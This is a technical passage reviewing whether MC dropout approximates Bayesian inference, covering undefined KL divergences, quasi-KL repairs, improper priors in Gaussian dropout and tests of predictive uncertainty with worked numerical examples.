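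Gal and Ghahramani mainly apply their method to convolutional networks, which process an image by applying the same small set of weights, called a kernel, to every patch. They rewrite the convolution as a matrix product over patches and draw a separate mask for each patch, so a kernel can be dropped at one patch and kept at another in the same pass. They describe this as a distinct random variable for each pair of kernel and patch, with the means tied together.

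Drawing a new mask for each patch changes the model. In a standard Bayesian convolutional network, a kernel is one unknown that applies to the whole image. Drawing a separate mask for each data point leaves the expected loss unchanged because the log-likelihood is a sum over data points. But the log-likelihood of one image is not a sum over its patches, since later layers combine them before the network makes a prediction. Separate masks for each patch therefore change the expected loss as well as its noise, and the fitted distribution is no longer over a single set of shared kernels.

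### Classification and deeper networks

For classification, the log-likelihood of a data point is the log of the softmax probability of its true class. The usual classification loss is minus the average of these log-likelihoods, so it replaces the squared error. As with the squared error, one mask per data point gives an unbiased estimate, and the KL term is the same.

This model has no observation noise, so it has no $\tau$ to adjust. Setting $\tau = 1$ in the identity gives $\lambda = p\,l^2/(2N)$, so the weight decay and the length-scale determine each other. With $p = 0.9$, $N = 1000$ and $l = 1$, the matching decay is 0.00045. A decay of 0.0001 would instead imply a length-scale of about 0.47.

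With more layers, $q$ gives each weight matrix its own masked rows, and the matrices are independent of one another under $q$. The KL divergence becomes a sum over layers and contributes one weight-decay term for each:

$$\sum_{i}\frac{p_i\,l_i^2}{2\tau N}\|M_i\|^2.$$

The likelihood term is unchanged except that the prediction now passes through all the masked matrices. For the finite Bayesian network, the extension requires nothing else. However, $q$ is restricted to treat the layers as independent, which they usually would not be in the true posterior. A ReLU network without biases computes the same function if one layer's weights double and the next layer's halve, so the data constrain the two layers jointly.

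A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one process into the covariance function of the next. Gal and Ghahramani use a different covariance function after the first layer, because repeating the original would multiply two random Gaussian matrices, and the product would have a complicated prior. The new function is an integral over random biases, which they approximate with a single draw. For the first layer they had used $K$ draws, so the approximation could improve with width. A single draw does not guarantee this improvement, so the step from a full deep Gaussian process to a deep dropout network is rougher than the one-layer derivation suggests.

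The same approach applies to other kinds of noise. Masking individual weights instead of whole rows gives DropConnect, and multiplying units by Gaussian random numbers with mean 1 gives Gaussian dropout. In each case, we write the random weights as a fixed function of trained matrices and random numbers, and the likelihood term is handled as before. But the KL term must be derived again for each kind of noise, because the penalty $\tfrac{p\,l^2}{2}\|m_i\|^2$ came from a mixture of two Gaussians, one of them centred at zero. A new kind of noise has this sort of Bayesian reading only if some prior makes its KL term match the penalty used to train the network.

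## Is that KL divergence well defined?

The derivation gives each row of weights a mixture of two narrow Gaussians, but dropout itself either sets a row to exactly zero or leaves it at exactly its trained value. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, showed that the KL divergence from this two-valued distribution to a Gaussian prior, or to the resulting posterior, is undefined. Ghahramani had also written the original argument with Gal.

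### Two spikes and a smooth curve

For a single weight with trained value $m = 1$ and keep probability $p = 0.9$, the prior is a smooth bell curve over the number line. Dropout's distribution has two spikes, with probability 0.1 at 0 and 0.9 at 1.

If we divide the line into bins of width $h$, the bin around 1 has probability 0.9 under dropout and about $0.242h$ under the prior, which is the height of the prior's density at 1 times the bin width. As the bins get narrower, the first probability stays at 0.9 and the second goes to zero, so their ratio grows without limit. The KL divergence between the binned distributions is about $1.044 - \log h$, which is 3.3 for bins of width 0.1, 8.0 for width 0.001 and 14.9 for width $10^{-6}$. Making the bins ten times narrower adds 2.3 each time, so there is no finite limit to use as the KL divergence between the original distributions.

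$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is defined only if every set with probability zero under $p$ also has probability zero under $q$. Here the pair of points $\{0, 1\}$ has probability zero under the prior and probability one under dropout. The pair also has probability zero under the posterior, because multiplying a smooth prior by a likelihood can't put probability on isolated points. Some authors set the divergence to infinity in such cases, but it would then be infinite for every value of $m$, so we couldn't choose $m$ by minimising it.

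### The divergence for one weight

Restoring a little Gaussian noise makes the divergence finite. Write $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ for the entropy of the mask. For one weight with a standard normal prior and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, much smaller than the gap between the spikes, the entropy and prior terms of the original derivation each contain a $\log 2\pi$ that cancels, and they add up to

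$$\mathrm{KL} \approx -H(p) - \log\sigma - \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big(pm^2 + \sigma^2\big).$$

For $p = 0.9$, $m = 1$ and $\log\sigma = -76$, this is $-0.325 + 76 - 0.5 + 0.45 \approx 75.6$, of which only the 0.45 depends on $m$.

The KL formulas in Gal and Ghahramani's appendix depend on $m$ in the same way but have different constants. The formula for a weight matrix contains $\sigma^2 - \log\sigma^2 - 1$ for each weight, where the derivation above gives half of that, so the noise terms total 151 instead of 75.5. A more general formula at the end of the appendix gives 74.7 for this example, because it keeps the $\log 2\pi$ from the entropy and omits the matching one from the prior. These errors don't change the gradient with respect to $m$, so they don't affect dropout training.

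### Added noise and discretised weights

Gal and Ghahramani's own fix was to keep $\sigma$ above zero. This gives a legitimate variational problem, but the value of the divergence then depends mostly on an arbitrary choice of $\sigma$.

In *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his thesis, Gal proposed a different repair. It restricts the weights to a finite grid of numbers that a computer can represent and gives each grid point a prior probability proportional to $e^{-l^2w^2/2}$. The prior and the approximate posterior then put probability on the same points, and the KL divergence is an ordinary sum. For one weight with $l = 1$ and grid spacing $\Delta$,

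$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12 pm^2 + \tfrac12\log 2\pi - H(p) - \log\Delta,$$

which is $1.044 - \log\Delta$ in the example, the same as in the calculation with bins.

Gal remarked that the discretised version has no diverging terms and gives a tighter bound. It has no terms in $\sigma$, but $-\log\Delta$ still grows without limit as the grid spacing $\Delta$ shrinks. The divergence is 17.2 with a spacing of $10^{-7}$, roughly the precision of 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1. With a spacing of $10^{-33}$ it is about 77, slightly more than with added noise. The discretised bound is tighter only when the spacing is more than about four times $\sigma$.

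A grid also makes training difficult, since gradient descent requires $m$ to vary continuously. Gal relaxed the problem by letting the weights take any value during optimisation. Hron and colleagues objected that the thesis doesn't specify the relaxation, and that choosing whichever one gave the right gradient would make the argument circular.

Their solution was to subtract the part that diverges. With added noise, that part is $-\log(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi e})$ for each weight, which is minus the entropy of the noise. On the grid it is $-\log\Delta$. In the example, $75.625 - 74.581$ and $77.044 - 76$ both equal 1.044. Hron and colleagues proved that the two repairs have the same limit in general:

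$$\mathrm{QKL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb E_q\!\left[\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right].$$

"Variational Bayesian Dropout: Pitfalls and Fixes" introduces the quasi-KL divergence. It has the same form as the usual KL formula, except that $q(w)$ is the probability of a point and $p(w)$ is the value of a density at that point.

The theorem requires the prior to have a continuous density, and the approximate posterior to put its probability on a finite set of points or on a countable set within a bounded region. The points must have rational coordinates, and any number stored on a computer is rational. The noise must be Gaussian and shrink to zero, the grid must have equal cells, and a technical condition limits how fast the log density can grow. The subtracted quantity depends on neither the prior nor the approximate posterior, so it does not change during training.

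The theorem also holds without the assumption of randomly placed means, which Gal's own proof uses in the thesis appendix *KL condition*. Hron and colleagues added that modern networks start with rows whose norm is roughly constant however many entries they have, so rows with more entries needn't have better-separated components.

### What the quasi-KL divergence measures

Write $S$ for the set of points that have probability under $q$, and $Z_S$ for the sum of the target's density over those points. The quasi-KL divergence then splits into

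$$\mathrm{QKL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_S) - \log Z_S,$$

where $p_S$ is the target's density on those points, rescaled to sum to one. In the example, the prior's density is 0.399 at zero and 0.242 at 1, so $Z_S = 0.641$ and $p_S$ assigns the points probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. The KL term is 0.599 and $-\log Z_S$ is 0.445, which again add up to 1.044.

The KL term compares the probabilities that $q$ assigns to its points with the target's relative heights at those points. The other term is lower when the points lie where the target is high. Without it, $q$ could achieve the best possible value by reducing the KL term to zero with two points far out in the tail, as long as their probabilities matched the target's relative heights there.

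The quasi-KL divergence doesn't measure distance from the target the way the ordinary KL divergence does. Its minimum for a given $S$ is $-\log Z_S$, not zero, and it can be negative. It also depends on the units of the weights. If we measure a weight in units a hundred times smaller, its density falls by a factor of 100 and the quasi-KL divergence rises by 4.6, although neither distribution has changed. The ordinary KL divergence would stay the same.

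Hron and colleagues extended the added-noise limit to distributions on a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat subspace. For these, the subtracted quantity depends only on the subspace's dimension. With a grid, it would also depend on the subspace's orientation, so the two repairs no longer give the same result.

They used the extended theorem to check that minimising the new quantity gives reasonable answers. Suppose the target is a two-dimensional Gaussian with variance 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and we must approximate it with a Gaussian on a line through the centre. We can match the target's profile exactly on either axis, which leaves $-\log Z_S = 0.919$ on the long axis and 1.612 on the short one. The long axis is therefore better by $\log 2$. In general, the best subspace contains the directions in which the target varies most. Principal component analysis, a standard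 way of summarising data by their main directions of variation, gives the same answer.

That is reassuring about where the approximation is placed, but less so about its uncertainty. In the two-dimensional example, the best line has zero variance along the short axis, where the target has variance 1. The example also uses Gaussians instead of dropout masks. Hron and colleagues left open whether minimising the quasi-KL divergence gives a sensible approximation to a network's posterior.

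### What this changes for training and tuning

For a fixed length-scale and keep probability, all the versions of the divergence have the same gradient, $p\,l^2 m$, with respect to the trained weight $m$. They therefore give the same weight decay, the same trained matrices and the same MC dropout predictions. We can still say that dropout training approximately minimises a KL divergence for some fixed $\sigma$ above zero, or a quasi-KL divergence in the limit as $\sigma$ goes to zero.

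The discarded terms matter once someone uses the ELBO to choose settings. With a prior length-scale of $l$, the one-weight divergence becomes

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx -H(p) - \log\sigma - \log l - \tfrac12 + \tfrac{l^2}{2}\big(pm^2 + \sigma^2\big).$$

If we set $m = 0$ and $l = 1/\sigma$, the approximate posterior and the prior are the same Gaussian, and the true divergence is zero. In a layer of 10,000 weights, this lowers the divergence by about 760,000. The resulting network ignores its inputs, but even if this reduces the log-likelihood by 100 on each of 1,000 data points, the total reduction is only 100,000 and the ELBO still goes up. Gal described this failure. For any fixed amount of data, if $\sigma$ is small enough, a model that predicts the same average everywhere has the highest ELBO. The thesis avoids this by choosing $l$ with validation data.

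The quasi-KL divergence doesn't solve this. At $m = 0$ it equals $0.919 - \log l$, which falls without limit as $l$ grows. Subtracting it from the expected log-likelihood also doesn't give a lower bound on the log evidence. Hron and colleagues suggested this might explain why people who use dropout to estimate uncertainty usually have to find the prior's settings by grid search.

Comparing networks of different sizes is just as unreliable. An extra weight like the one in the example adds about 76 to the KL divergence if $\sigma = 10^{-33}$ but about 4 if $\sigma = 0.01$, so the choice of $\sigma$ can determine which network has the higher ELBO.

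The keep probability $p$ is a less extreme case, because $\log\sigma$ cancels when we compare two values of $p$ for the same network. The missing $H(p)$ still affects the comparison, though, and Gal warned that terms in $p$ "can change arbitrarily" without violating the KL condition. Anyone who learns the keep probability by gradient descent therefore has to justify those terms separately.

Gal tested whether the ELBO could guide the choice of keep probability in ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units. With the noise precision $\tau$ set to 50 or 20, keep probabilities with a higher ELBO also gave a higher test log-likelihood. With $\tau = 10$, a keep probability of 0.5 had a higher ELBO than no dropout but a worse test log-likelihood. The two measures agreed again with a thousand times as much data, which suggests that the KL term had been dominating the objective. Gal also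 considered other explanations, including a misspecified prior, misspecified constants, and the possibility that $p$ is part of the model rather than the approximation, but did not settle on one.

The missing term for $\tau$ is $\tfrac{ND}{2}\log\tau$, for $N$ data points with $D$ outputs each. Tuning $\tau$ without it drives $\tau$ to zero, because the penalty for errors vanishes as the noise variance grows. With the term restored, the best $1/\tau$ for given weights is the average squared error per output over data points and masks. The divergence from the prior doesn't involve $\tau$, so its large constants also cancel when comparing values of $\tau$. However, each value of $\tau$ defines a different model, and the gap between the ELBO and the log evidence may be larger for some values than for others.

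### Gaussian dropout and its improper prior

In Gaussian dropout, the random multipliers have mean 1 and a variance $\alpha$ that the user chooses. Setting $\alpha = (1-p)/p$ matches the relative spread of ordinary dropout, so $p = 0.9$ corresponds to $\alpha = 1/9$. In *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015) offered what they called "a firm Bayesian justification" for this method.

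In the simpler of their two versions, each weight has its own noise and the approximate posterior $q(w) = \mathcal N(\theta, \alpha\theta^2)$, where $\theta$ is the trained value. This is an ordinary Gaussian with a density everywhere, so it has no spikes. The difficulty lies in the prior. Kingma and colleagues wanted to derive dropout without any weight decay, so they needed a prior for which the KL term doesn't depend on $\theta$. The only one is the log-uniform prior, $p(w) = C/|w|$, which spreads probability evenly over $\log|w|$. Writing $w = \theta(1 + \sqrt\alpha\,\varepsilon)$ with $\varepsilon$ standard normal gives

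$$\mathrm{KL} = -\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\,\alpha\theta^2) + \mathbb E\log|w| - \log C = -\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\,\alpha) + \mathbb E\log|1 + \sqrt\alpha\,\varepsilon| - \log C,$$

because the $\log|\theta|$ in the first term cancels the one in the second. Kingma and colleagues also read this KL term as a penalty on the number of significant digits that the approximate posterior stores for each weight.

This prior can't be a probability distribution. It gives the same probability to weights between 1 and 10 as to weights between 10 and 100, or between 0.01 and 0.1, and there are infinitely many such ranges, so the probabilities can't add up to 1. Statisticians call such a prior improper. Improper priors are sometimes harmless, because combining them with the data can still give a proper posterior. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) proves that the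 posterior here is generally improper. This happens if, for some weight, the likelihood is continuous and above zero when that weight is zero. Common networks meet this condition, because setting one weight to zero rarely makes the observed data impossible.

Their example is logistic regression with one weight, where the probability of $y = 1$ is $1/(1 + e^{-xw})$. Suppose we observe $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. Near $w = 0$ the likelihood is about one half, so each tenfold range of small positive weights contributes about $\tfrac12 C\log 10$ to the evidence. For large positive $w$ the likelihood approaches 1, so each tenfold range contributes nearly $C\log 10$. The evidence integral therefore diverges at both ends, and dividing by it can't give a posterior. The standard derivation for ordinary dropout avoids this problem because its Gaussian prior is proper.

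Truncating the prior at both ends would make it proper. Neklyudov and colleagues did this in *Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise* (2017), after concluding that the untruncated prior makes "the whole probabilistic model flawed". But Hron and colleagues showed that the posterior then depends heavily on the cut-offs. In the logistic example, the same single observation gives a posterior mean of about 14.7 if $\log|w|$ can range from $-5$ to 5, and about 1,100 if it can range from $-10$ to 10. Widening the range in other ways can make the mean approach zero or any positive number, so the cut-offs are prior assumptions that need their own justification.

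In Kingma and colleagues' other version, all the weights in a row share one random multiplier, as they do when dropout masks a unit. A row with trained values $(2, -1)$ therefore always lies on the line through $(2, -1)$ and the origin. A line has probability zero under any prior with a density over the plane, so the divergence is again undefined. An alternative is to treat only the multipliers as unknown and the trained values as fixed parameters of the model. Hron and colleagues agreed that this gives a valid approximate posterior for the multipliers, but noted that it leaves all the network's weights unregularised, which could cause serious overfitting.

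### Reading the objective as penalised likelihood

Gaussian dropout with a log-uniform prior often works well in practice despite having no posterior to approximate. Hron and colleagues proposed reading its objective as penalised maximum likelihood, which means fitting the data while penalising certain parameter values. For an approximate posterior with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they found an exact formula for the KL term up to a constant. It depends only on $u = \mu^2/2\sigma^2$ and increases with $u$, so the penalty is higher for weights that are large relative to their noise.

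If $\alpha$ is fixed, then $u = 1/(2\alpha)$ is fixed and the penalty is the same for all weights, so training just maximises the average log-likelihood under the noise. If training also learns a separate $\alpha$ for each weight, the penalty pushes each $\alpha$ up until the worse fit to the data outweighs the lower penalty. Weights that aren't needed to fit the data become almost pure noise, and one can then delete them. This explains the very sparse networks that researchers had obtained with the method, without invoking Bayesian inference. Hron and colleagues compared the method with the lasso, a regression method that removes variables by penalising the absolute size of their coefficients.

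On this reading, the spread of $q$ doesn't have its usual meaning of posterior uncertainty, but we are now free to choose the weight of the penalty relative to the likelihood. *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (2021) develops a similar view, in which variational dropout is a way to adapt the noise during training, with an effective penalty on the weights that one can compute numerically.

### Attempts to restore a proper prior

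Kharitonov, Molchanov and Vetrov (2018), in *Variational Dropout via Empirical Bayes*, replaced the log-uniform prior with a separate Gaussian prior for each weight and chose each prior's variance to maximise the ELBO. The best variance is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$, which reduces the KL term to

$$\tfrac12\log\!\left(1 + \frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\right) = \tfrac12\log\!\left(1 + \frac1\alpha\right) \quad\text{when } \sigma^2 = \alpha\mu^2.$$

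At $\alpha = 1/9$, this divergence is 1.15 for every weight, regardless of its trained value. When $\alpha$ is fixed, the objective is therefore the same as in Gaussian dropout, but the priors and the posterior are now proper.

When they learned $\alpha$ during training, the results were close to those of the earlier method. On MNIST, the error was 0.76% with 132-fold compression, compared with 0.81% and 136-fold for the earlier method. On CIFAR-10, it was 7.75% with 34-fold compression, compared with 8.08% and 38-fold. They tested the networks with every weight fixed at its mean, so the experiment supports the method for compressing networks but provides no evidence about its uncertainty estimates. For CIFAR-10, they also multiplied the KL term by 0.05 to prevent underfitting, which is easier to defend as penalised likelihood than as Bayesian inference.

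Choosing a prior from the data in this way is called empirical Bayes. A prior whose variance follows each trained weight no longer expresses a belief held before seeing the data. *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same method to make its KL term match dropout, and cites earlier work in which empirical Bayes slowed convergence and led to miscalibrated predictions in networks with independent weights. Kharitonov and colleagues claimed to have fixed only the improper prior. Their model has no singularity because its noise is independent for each weight, so their fix doesn't help with ordinary dropout, which zeroes a whole row at once.

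Liu, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior*, arrived at the same KL term by a different route. They gave the variance of each Gaussian prior a uniform distribution over an interval $[a, b]$, and approximated its posterior by a single point. They calculated the KL divergence between that point and the uniform distribution as $\log(b - a)$, a constant that can be ignored during training. But a single point has probability zero under a continuous uniform distribution, so this divergence is undefined for the same reason as in ordinary dropout. The value $\log(b-a)$ is actually the quasi-KL divergence. Their hierarchical prior therefore removes the improper prior on the weights but reintroduces the singularity in the distribution over their variances.

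## Does the spread of dropout predictions behave like posterior uncertainty?

However one interprets the KL divergence, we can check directly whether MC dropout predictions vary as posterior predictions would. Posterior uncertainty usually shrinks as relevant observations accumulate, and it is usually larger at inputs far from the data. With a fixed keep probability, the spread of dropout predictions doesn't shrink with more data as it should, even in a model with one weight. Results far from the data are mixed, and dropout networks with one hidden layer provably can't represent extra uncertainty in a gap between data points. Even so, the spread is often large enough where errors are likely to serve as a warning.

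### The mean and variance of random passes

To predict the output for a new input $x^*$, Gal and Ghahramani run the network $T$ times with a fresh mask each time. For a single output, call the results $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_T$. The predictive mean is their average, and the predictive variance is their sample variance plus the noise variance:

$$\bar y = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \hat y_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[y^*] \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \hat y_t^2 - \bar y^2.$$

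In the earlier two-unit example, the variance across masks was 109. With $\tau = 4.5$, the predictive variance is about 109.2, and nearly all of it comes from the masks.

The mean and variance leave out a lot, because the predictive distribution may have many peaks. To score a whole prediction against an observed value $y^*$, Gal and Ghahramani use the predictive log-likelihood

$$\log p(y^* \mid x^*) \approx \log\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathcal N\big(y^*;\, \hat y_t,\, \tau^{-1}\big)\right),$$

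which is high when the passes land near the observed value and $\tau$ matches the size of the errors.

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 forward passes to draw their plots and thought 10 were enough for a reasonable estimate of the mean. Estimating the spread can take more. If a prediction depends on only one weight, and dropout keeps that weight with probability $p = 0.9$, there is a 35% chance that all ten passes keep it and the estimated spread is zero.

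### The original tests

The first test in the 2016 paper used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on the earlier part of the record and used them to predict the rest. Neither the networks nor a Gaussian process with a standard smooth covariance function continued the seasonal cycle. At a point far beyond the training data, a ReLU network with dropout switched off predicted zero, with no indication that the prediction was unreliable. With MC dropout, the same network's prediction was no better but had wide error bars, as the Gaussian process's did.

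This demonstration used one curve and was judged by eye. The size of the error bars also varied a lot with the non-linearity. For a tanh network, Gal and Ghahramani drew a band of eight standard deviations, instead of the two they used for the others, to make it visible. However, they found that tanh networks with keep probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 ended training with almost the same uncertainty, and took this as a sign that both were converging to the moments of the Gaussian process.

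For classification, Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with dropout only before the last fully connected layer and $p = 0.5$. They then ran 100 passes on each of twelve successive rotations of an image of the digit 1. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. On the middle images, the raw scores for the competing classes overlapped across passes, and the softmax probability of a class could range from nearly 0 to nearly 1. They argued that a system should ask a person to label such an image. Again, there was no correct posterior to compare the spread with.

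The regression benchmarks were quantitative. On ten data sets, they compared dropout with an earlier variational method and with probabilistic backpropagation, another approximate Bayesian method for neural networks. The networks were small, with 50 hidden units, and the keep probabilities were 0.95 and 0.995. Dropout had the best test log-likelihood on all ten data sets, and its error was lower than or equal to that of the others on all but one. On Boston Housing, which has 506 data points, the results were:

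| Method | Test error (RMSE) | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier variational method | 4.32 | −2.90 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 3.01 | −2.57 |
| Same network without dropout | 3.07 | −2.59 |
| MC dropout | 2.97 | −2.46 |

The third row matters most for judging the uncertainty. A network without dropout, which has no spread across passes, scored within 0.02 of probabilistic backpropagation. Its only source of predictive variance was $\tau$, which Gal and Ghahramani tuned on validation data. Dropout improved the score by another 0.13, partly by making the predictions more accurate. The benchmark shows that dropout with a tuned noise level makes good predictions, but it provides little evidence about whether the spread across masks is the right size.

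The last test used reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. The agent moved around a simulated two-dimensional world, collecting red circles and avoiding green ones. It used Thompson sampling, which means drawing one model from the posterior and taking the action that model predicts is best. Each draw was a single pass with a random mask, at $p = 0.9$. After an initial period of random moves, this agent reached an average reward above 1 within 25 batches of training, while an agent that explored by taking occasional random actions needed 175. But the dropout agent seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches. Gal and Ghahramani attribute this to its continuing to sample random moves. An agent with a real posterior would explore less as it learned.

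### What happens as data accumulate

The simplest case in which to compare dropout with an exact posterior is a model with one weight. Suppose each observation is $y_n = w + \text{noise}$, with $\tau = 1$, a prior length-scale of $l = 1$ and $N$ observations whose mean is $\bar y = 2$. The prior is then a standard normal distribution. Precisions add when we multiply Gaussians, so the exact posterior has precision $N + 1$, and

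$$\text{posterior mean} = \frac{N\bar y}{N+1}, \qquad \text{posterior standard deviation} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N+1}}.$$

The standard deviation is 0.30 for $N = 10$ and 0.03 for $N = 1000$.

For dropout, we write $w = zm$, where $z$ is 1 with probability $p = 0.9$ and 0 otherwise. Training chooses $m$ to minimise the expected squared error plus the weight decay that matches the prior:

$$\frac12\sum_{n=1}^N \mathbb E\big[(y_n - zm)^2\big] + \frac p2 m^2 = \frac12\sum_{n=1}^N y_n^2 - pN\bar y\,m + \frac{pN}{2}m^2 + \frac p2 m^2.$$

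The right-hand side uses $\mathbb E[z] = \mathbb E[z^2] = p$. Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives $-pN\bar y + pNm + pm = 0$, so $p$ cancels and

$$m = \frac{N\bar y}{N+1}, \qquad \text{dropout standard deviation} = m\sqrt{p(1-p)} = 0.3\,m.$$

As $N$ increases from 10 to 1000, $m$ rises from 1.82 to 2.00 and the standard deviation of dropout's distribution rises from 0.55 to 0.60. Dropout's distribution widens slightly because more data reduce the relative strength of the prior and let $m$ move away from zero. The posterior becomes about ten times narrower over the same range, and at $N = 1000$ dropout's standard deviation is 19 times the posterior's.

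The average prediction, $pm$, is also too low, tending to 1.8 even though the observations average 2. With 1,000 observations, 1.8 is about six posterior standard deviations below the posterior mean.

Because dropout's relative spread is fixed, dropout can also understate uncertainty. If the ten observations had averaged 0.2 instead of 2, the posterior standard deviation would still be 0.30, but dropout's would be 0.055. So within the same network, dropout can be too uncertain about large weights and too confident about small ones.

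Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved a related result for any network architecture. If we duplicate every example in a data set, the distribution of dropout predictions doesn't change, so an agent that relies on it can't tell seeing some data once from seeing it a thousand times. In their proof, training minimises the average loss plus a regulariser, and copying the data changes neither term.

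The lemma assumes that the regulariser stays the same as the data set grows. In the variational derivation, the matching weight decay shrinks as $1/N$, as Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) point out in a footnote to *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. The lemma therefore describes the common practice of leaving the weight decay alone, not variational inference with a fixed prior. But even with the corrected scaling, the dropout spread can grow with more data. In the one-weight example, going from 10 observations to 20 with the same mean raises the dropout spread from 0.55 to 0.57, while the exact posterior's falls from 0.30 to 0.22.

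Osband and colleagues also worked out what happens when a prediction is the sum of $d$ weights, each with its own mask. The ratio of the spread to the mean is then

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{dp}}.$$

With $p = 0.9$, the ratio is a third for one weight and a thirtieth for a hundred. (Their formula for the trained weight contains $\lambda/d$ where the algebra gives $\lambda/p$, but this doesn't affect the ratio.) Widening the network reduces the spread, but adding data doesn't. A wide network may have about the right uncertainty for one data set size, but only by coincidence.

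The error matters when an agent has to choose between actions. Osband and colleagues studied a choice between two actions that give a reward with probabilities 0.5 and $0.5 + \varepsilon$. They proved that Thompson sampling with dropout loses reward at a constant rate indefinitely in this problem, while good methods make mistakes less and less often. If each action's estimate depends on one weight and $p = 0.9$, the agent picks the worse action 9.5% of the time however much it has learned, mostly because the mask has set the better action's estimate to zero. With 100 weights for each action and reward probabilities of 0.50 and 0.55, it still picks the worse action about 2% of the time.

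They found the same weakness in neural networks. In a regression using a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the dropout distribution didn't narrow as they added data. In a family of exploration problems where only one long sequence of actions earns a reward, dropout agents failed on the larger problems even after tuning. An ensemble of networks, each with a fixed random function added to its output, solved those larger problems.

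### Learning the keep probability

One reply is that the problem comes from holding $p$ fixed. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) agreed in *Concrete Dropout* that a network with a fixed $p$ can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and that shrinking them too far makes it fit the data badly. They proposed learning $p$ along with the weights, so that the dropout rate falls as the amount of data grows.

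This means restoring the entropy term that ordinary dropout training leaves out. For a layer with $K$ masked units, the relevant part of the KL divergence is

$$\frac{p\,l^2}{2}\|M\|^2 - K\,H(p),$$

The mask entropy $H(p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, so this term favours more dropout, while the log-likelihood favours less. The log-likelihood grows with the number of data points and eventually wins. (Gal and colleagues justify the entropy term with the discretised version of the KL divergence.)

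Gradient descent also needs a mask that changes smoothly with $p$. Gal and colleagues replace each random zero or one with

$$\tilde z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac1t\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

where $u$ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and the temperature $t$ is 0.1. For $p = 0.9$, $u = 0.5$ gives a value very close to 1 and $u = 0.05$ gives about 0.0006. Most draws are therefore almost zeros and ones, but we can differentiate them with respect to $p$.

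*Concrete Dropout* tests its method of learning $p$ on data from $y = 2x + 8$ with noise of standard deviation 1, using three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the data set grew from 10 points to 10,000, the spread of predictions across dropout masks fell and the estimated noise approached its true value of 1. The keep probabilities rose from about 0.5 to between 0.6 and 0.8. The spread also fell as an agent gathered experience in a model-based control task, learning to balance a pendulum on a cart. So learning $p$ answers the objection that dropout's uncertainty can't shrink with data.

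Whether it shrinks to the right size is another matter, and Gal and colleagues didn't compare it with an exact posterior. In the one-weight example we can. Substituting the best $m$ into the ELBO leaves

$$p\,\frac{N^2\bar y^2}{2(N+1)} + H(p) + \text{constant},$$

which is highest when

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{N^2\bar y^2}{2(N+1)}.$$

For $N = 10$ the right-hand side is about 18, so the learned chance of dropping the weight is about one in eighty million. The same calculation for a sum of 100 weights, each with a standard normal prior and all sharing one learned $p$, has to be done numerically. The standard deviations of the predicted mean are:

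| Observations | Exact posterior, one weight | Dropout, $p = 0.9$, one weight | Learned $p$, one weight | Learned $p$, 100 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.0002 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.59 | below $10^{-40}$ | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.60 | below $10^{-400}$ | 0.15 |

The exact posterior for the sum of 100 weights is almost the same as for one weight (0.32 instead of 0.30 in the first row). With one weight, learning $p$ takes the spread from far too large to almost zero. With 100 weights, the spread falls so slowly that at 1,000 observations it is still about five times too large, and the learned $p$ is only 0.62. This is because dropping one weight out of a hundred barely harms the fit, while the entropy term rewards the randomness of all hundred masks.

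Experiments with real networks fit this pattern. On MNIST, Gal and colleagues found that learned dropout rates rose in most layers as they widened the network, and fell as they added training data. They reasonably interpreted the first effect as epistemic uncertainty growing with model size, but the 100-weight example shows the same effect when the exact posterior hardly changes.

On nine regression data sets, learned keep probabilities did about as well as hand-tuned ones. Gal and colleagues ranked four methods by test log-likelihood. Learned dropout with a final fit of the noise level had an average rank of 2.44, and hand-tuned dropout had 2.56. Without the final fit, learned dropout came last with 3.56. On a road-scene segmentation task, learned dropout slightly improved accuracy and made the predicted probabilities better calibrated, meaning closer to the actual frequency of correct predictions.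 It also avoids a compute-intensive grid search, which was its practical purpose. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the keep probabilities improves the approximation as data accumulate, but note that it doesn't guarantee anything about the error relative to exact inference.

### A posterior made of 1,024 points

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, objected to the form of the dropout distribution. They fitted a curve as a weighted sum of ten fixed bumps, with true weights drawn from a standard normal distribution and observation noise of known size. The model is linear in its weights, so the exact posterior is a single ten-dimensional Gaussian. Dropout's approximation consists of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ isolated points, one for each mask. None of them coincided with the true weights, so dropout gave the true model zero probability.

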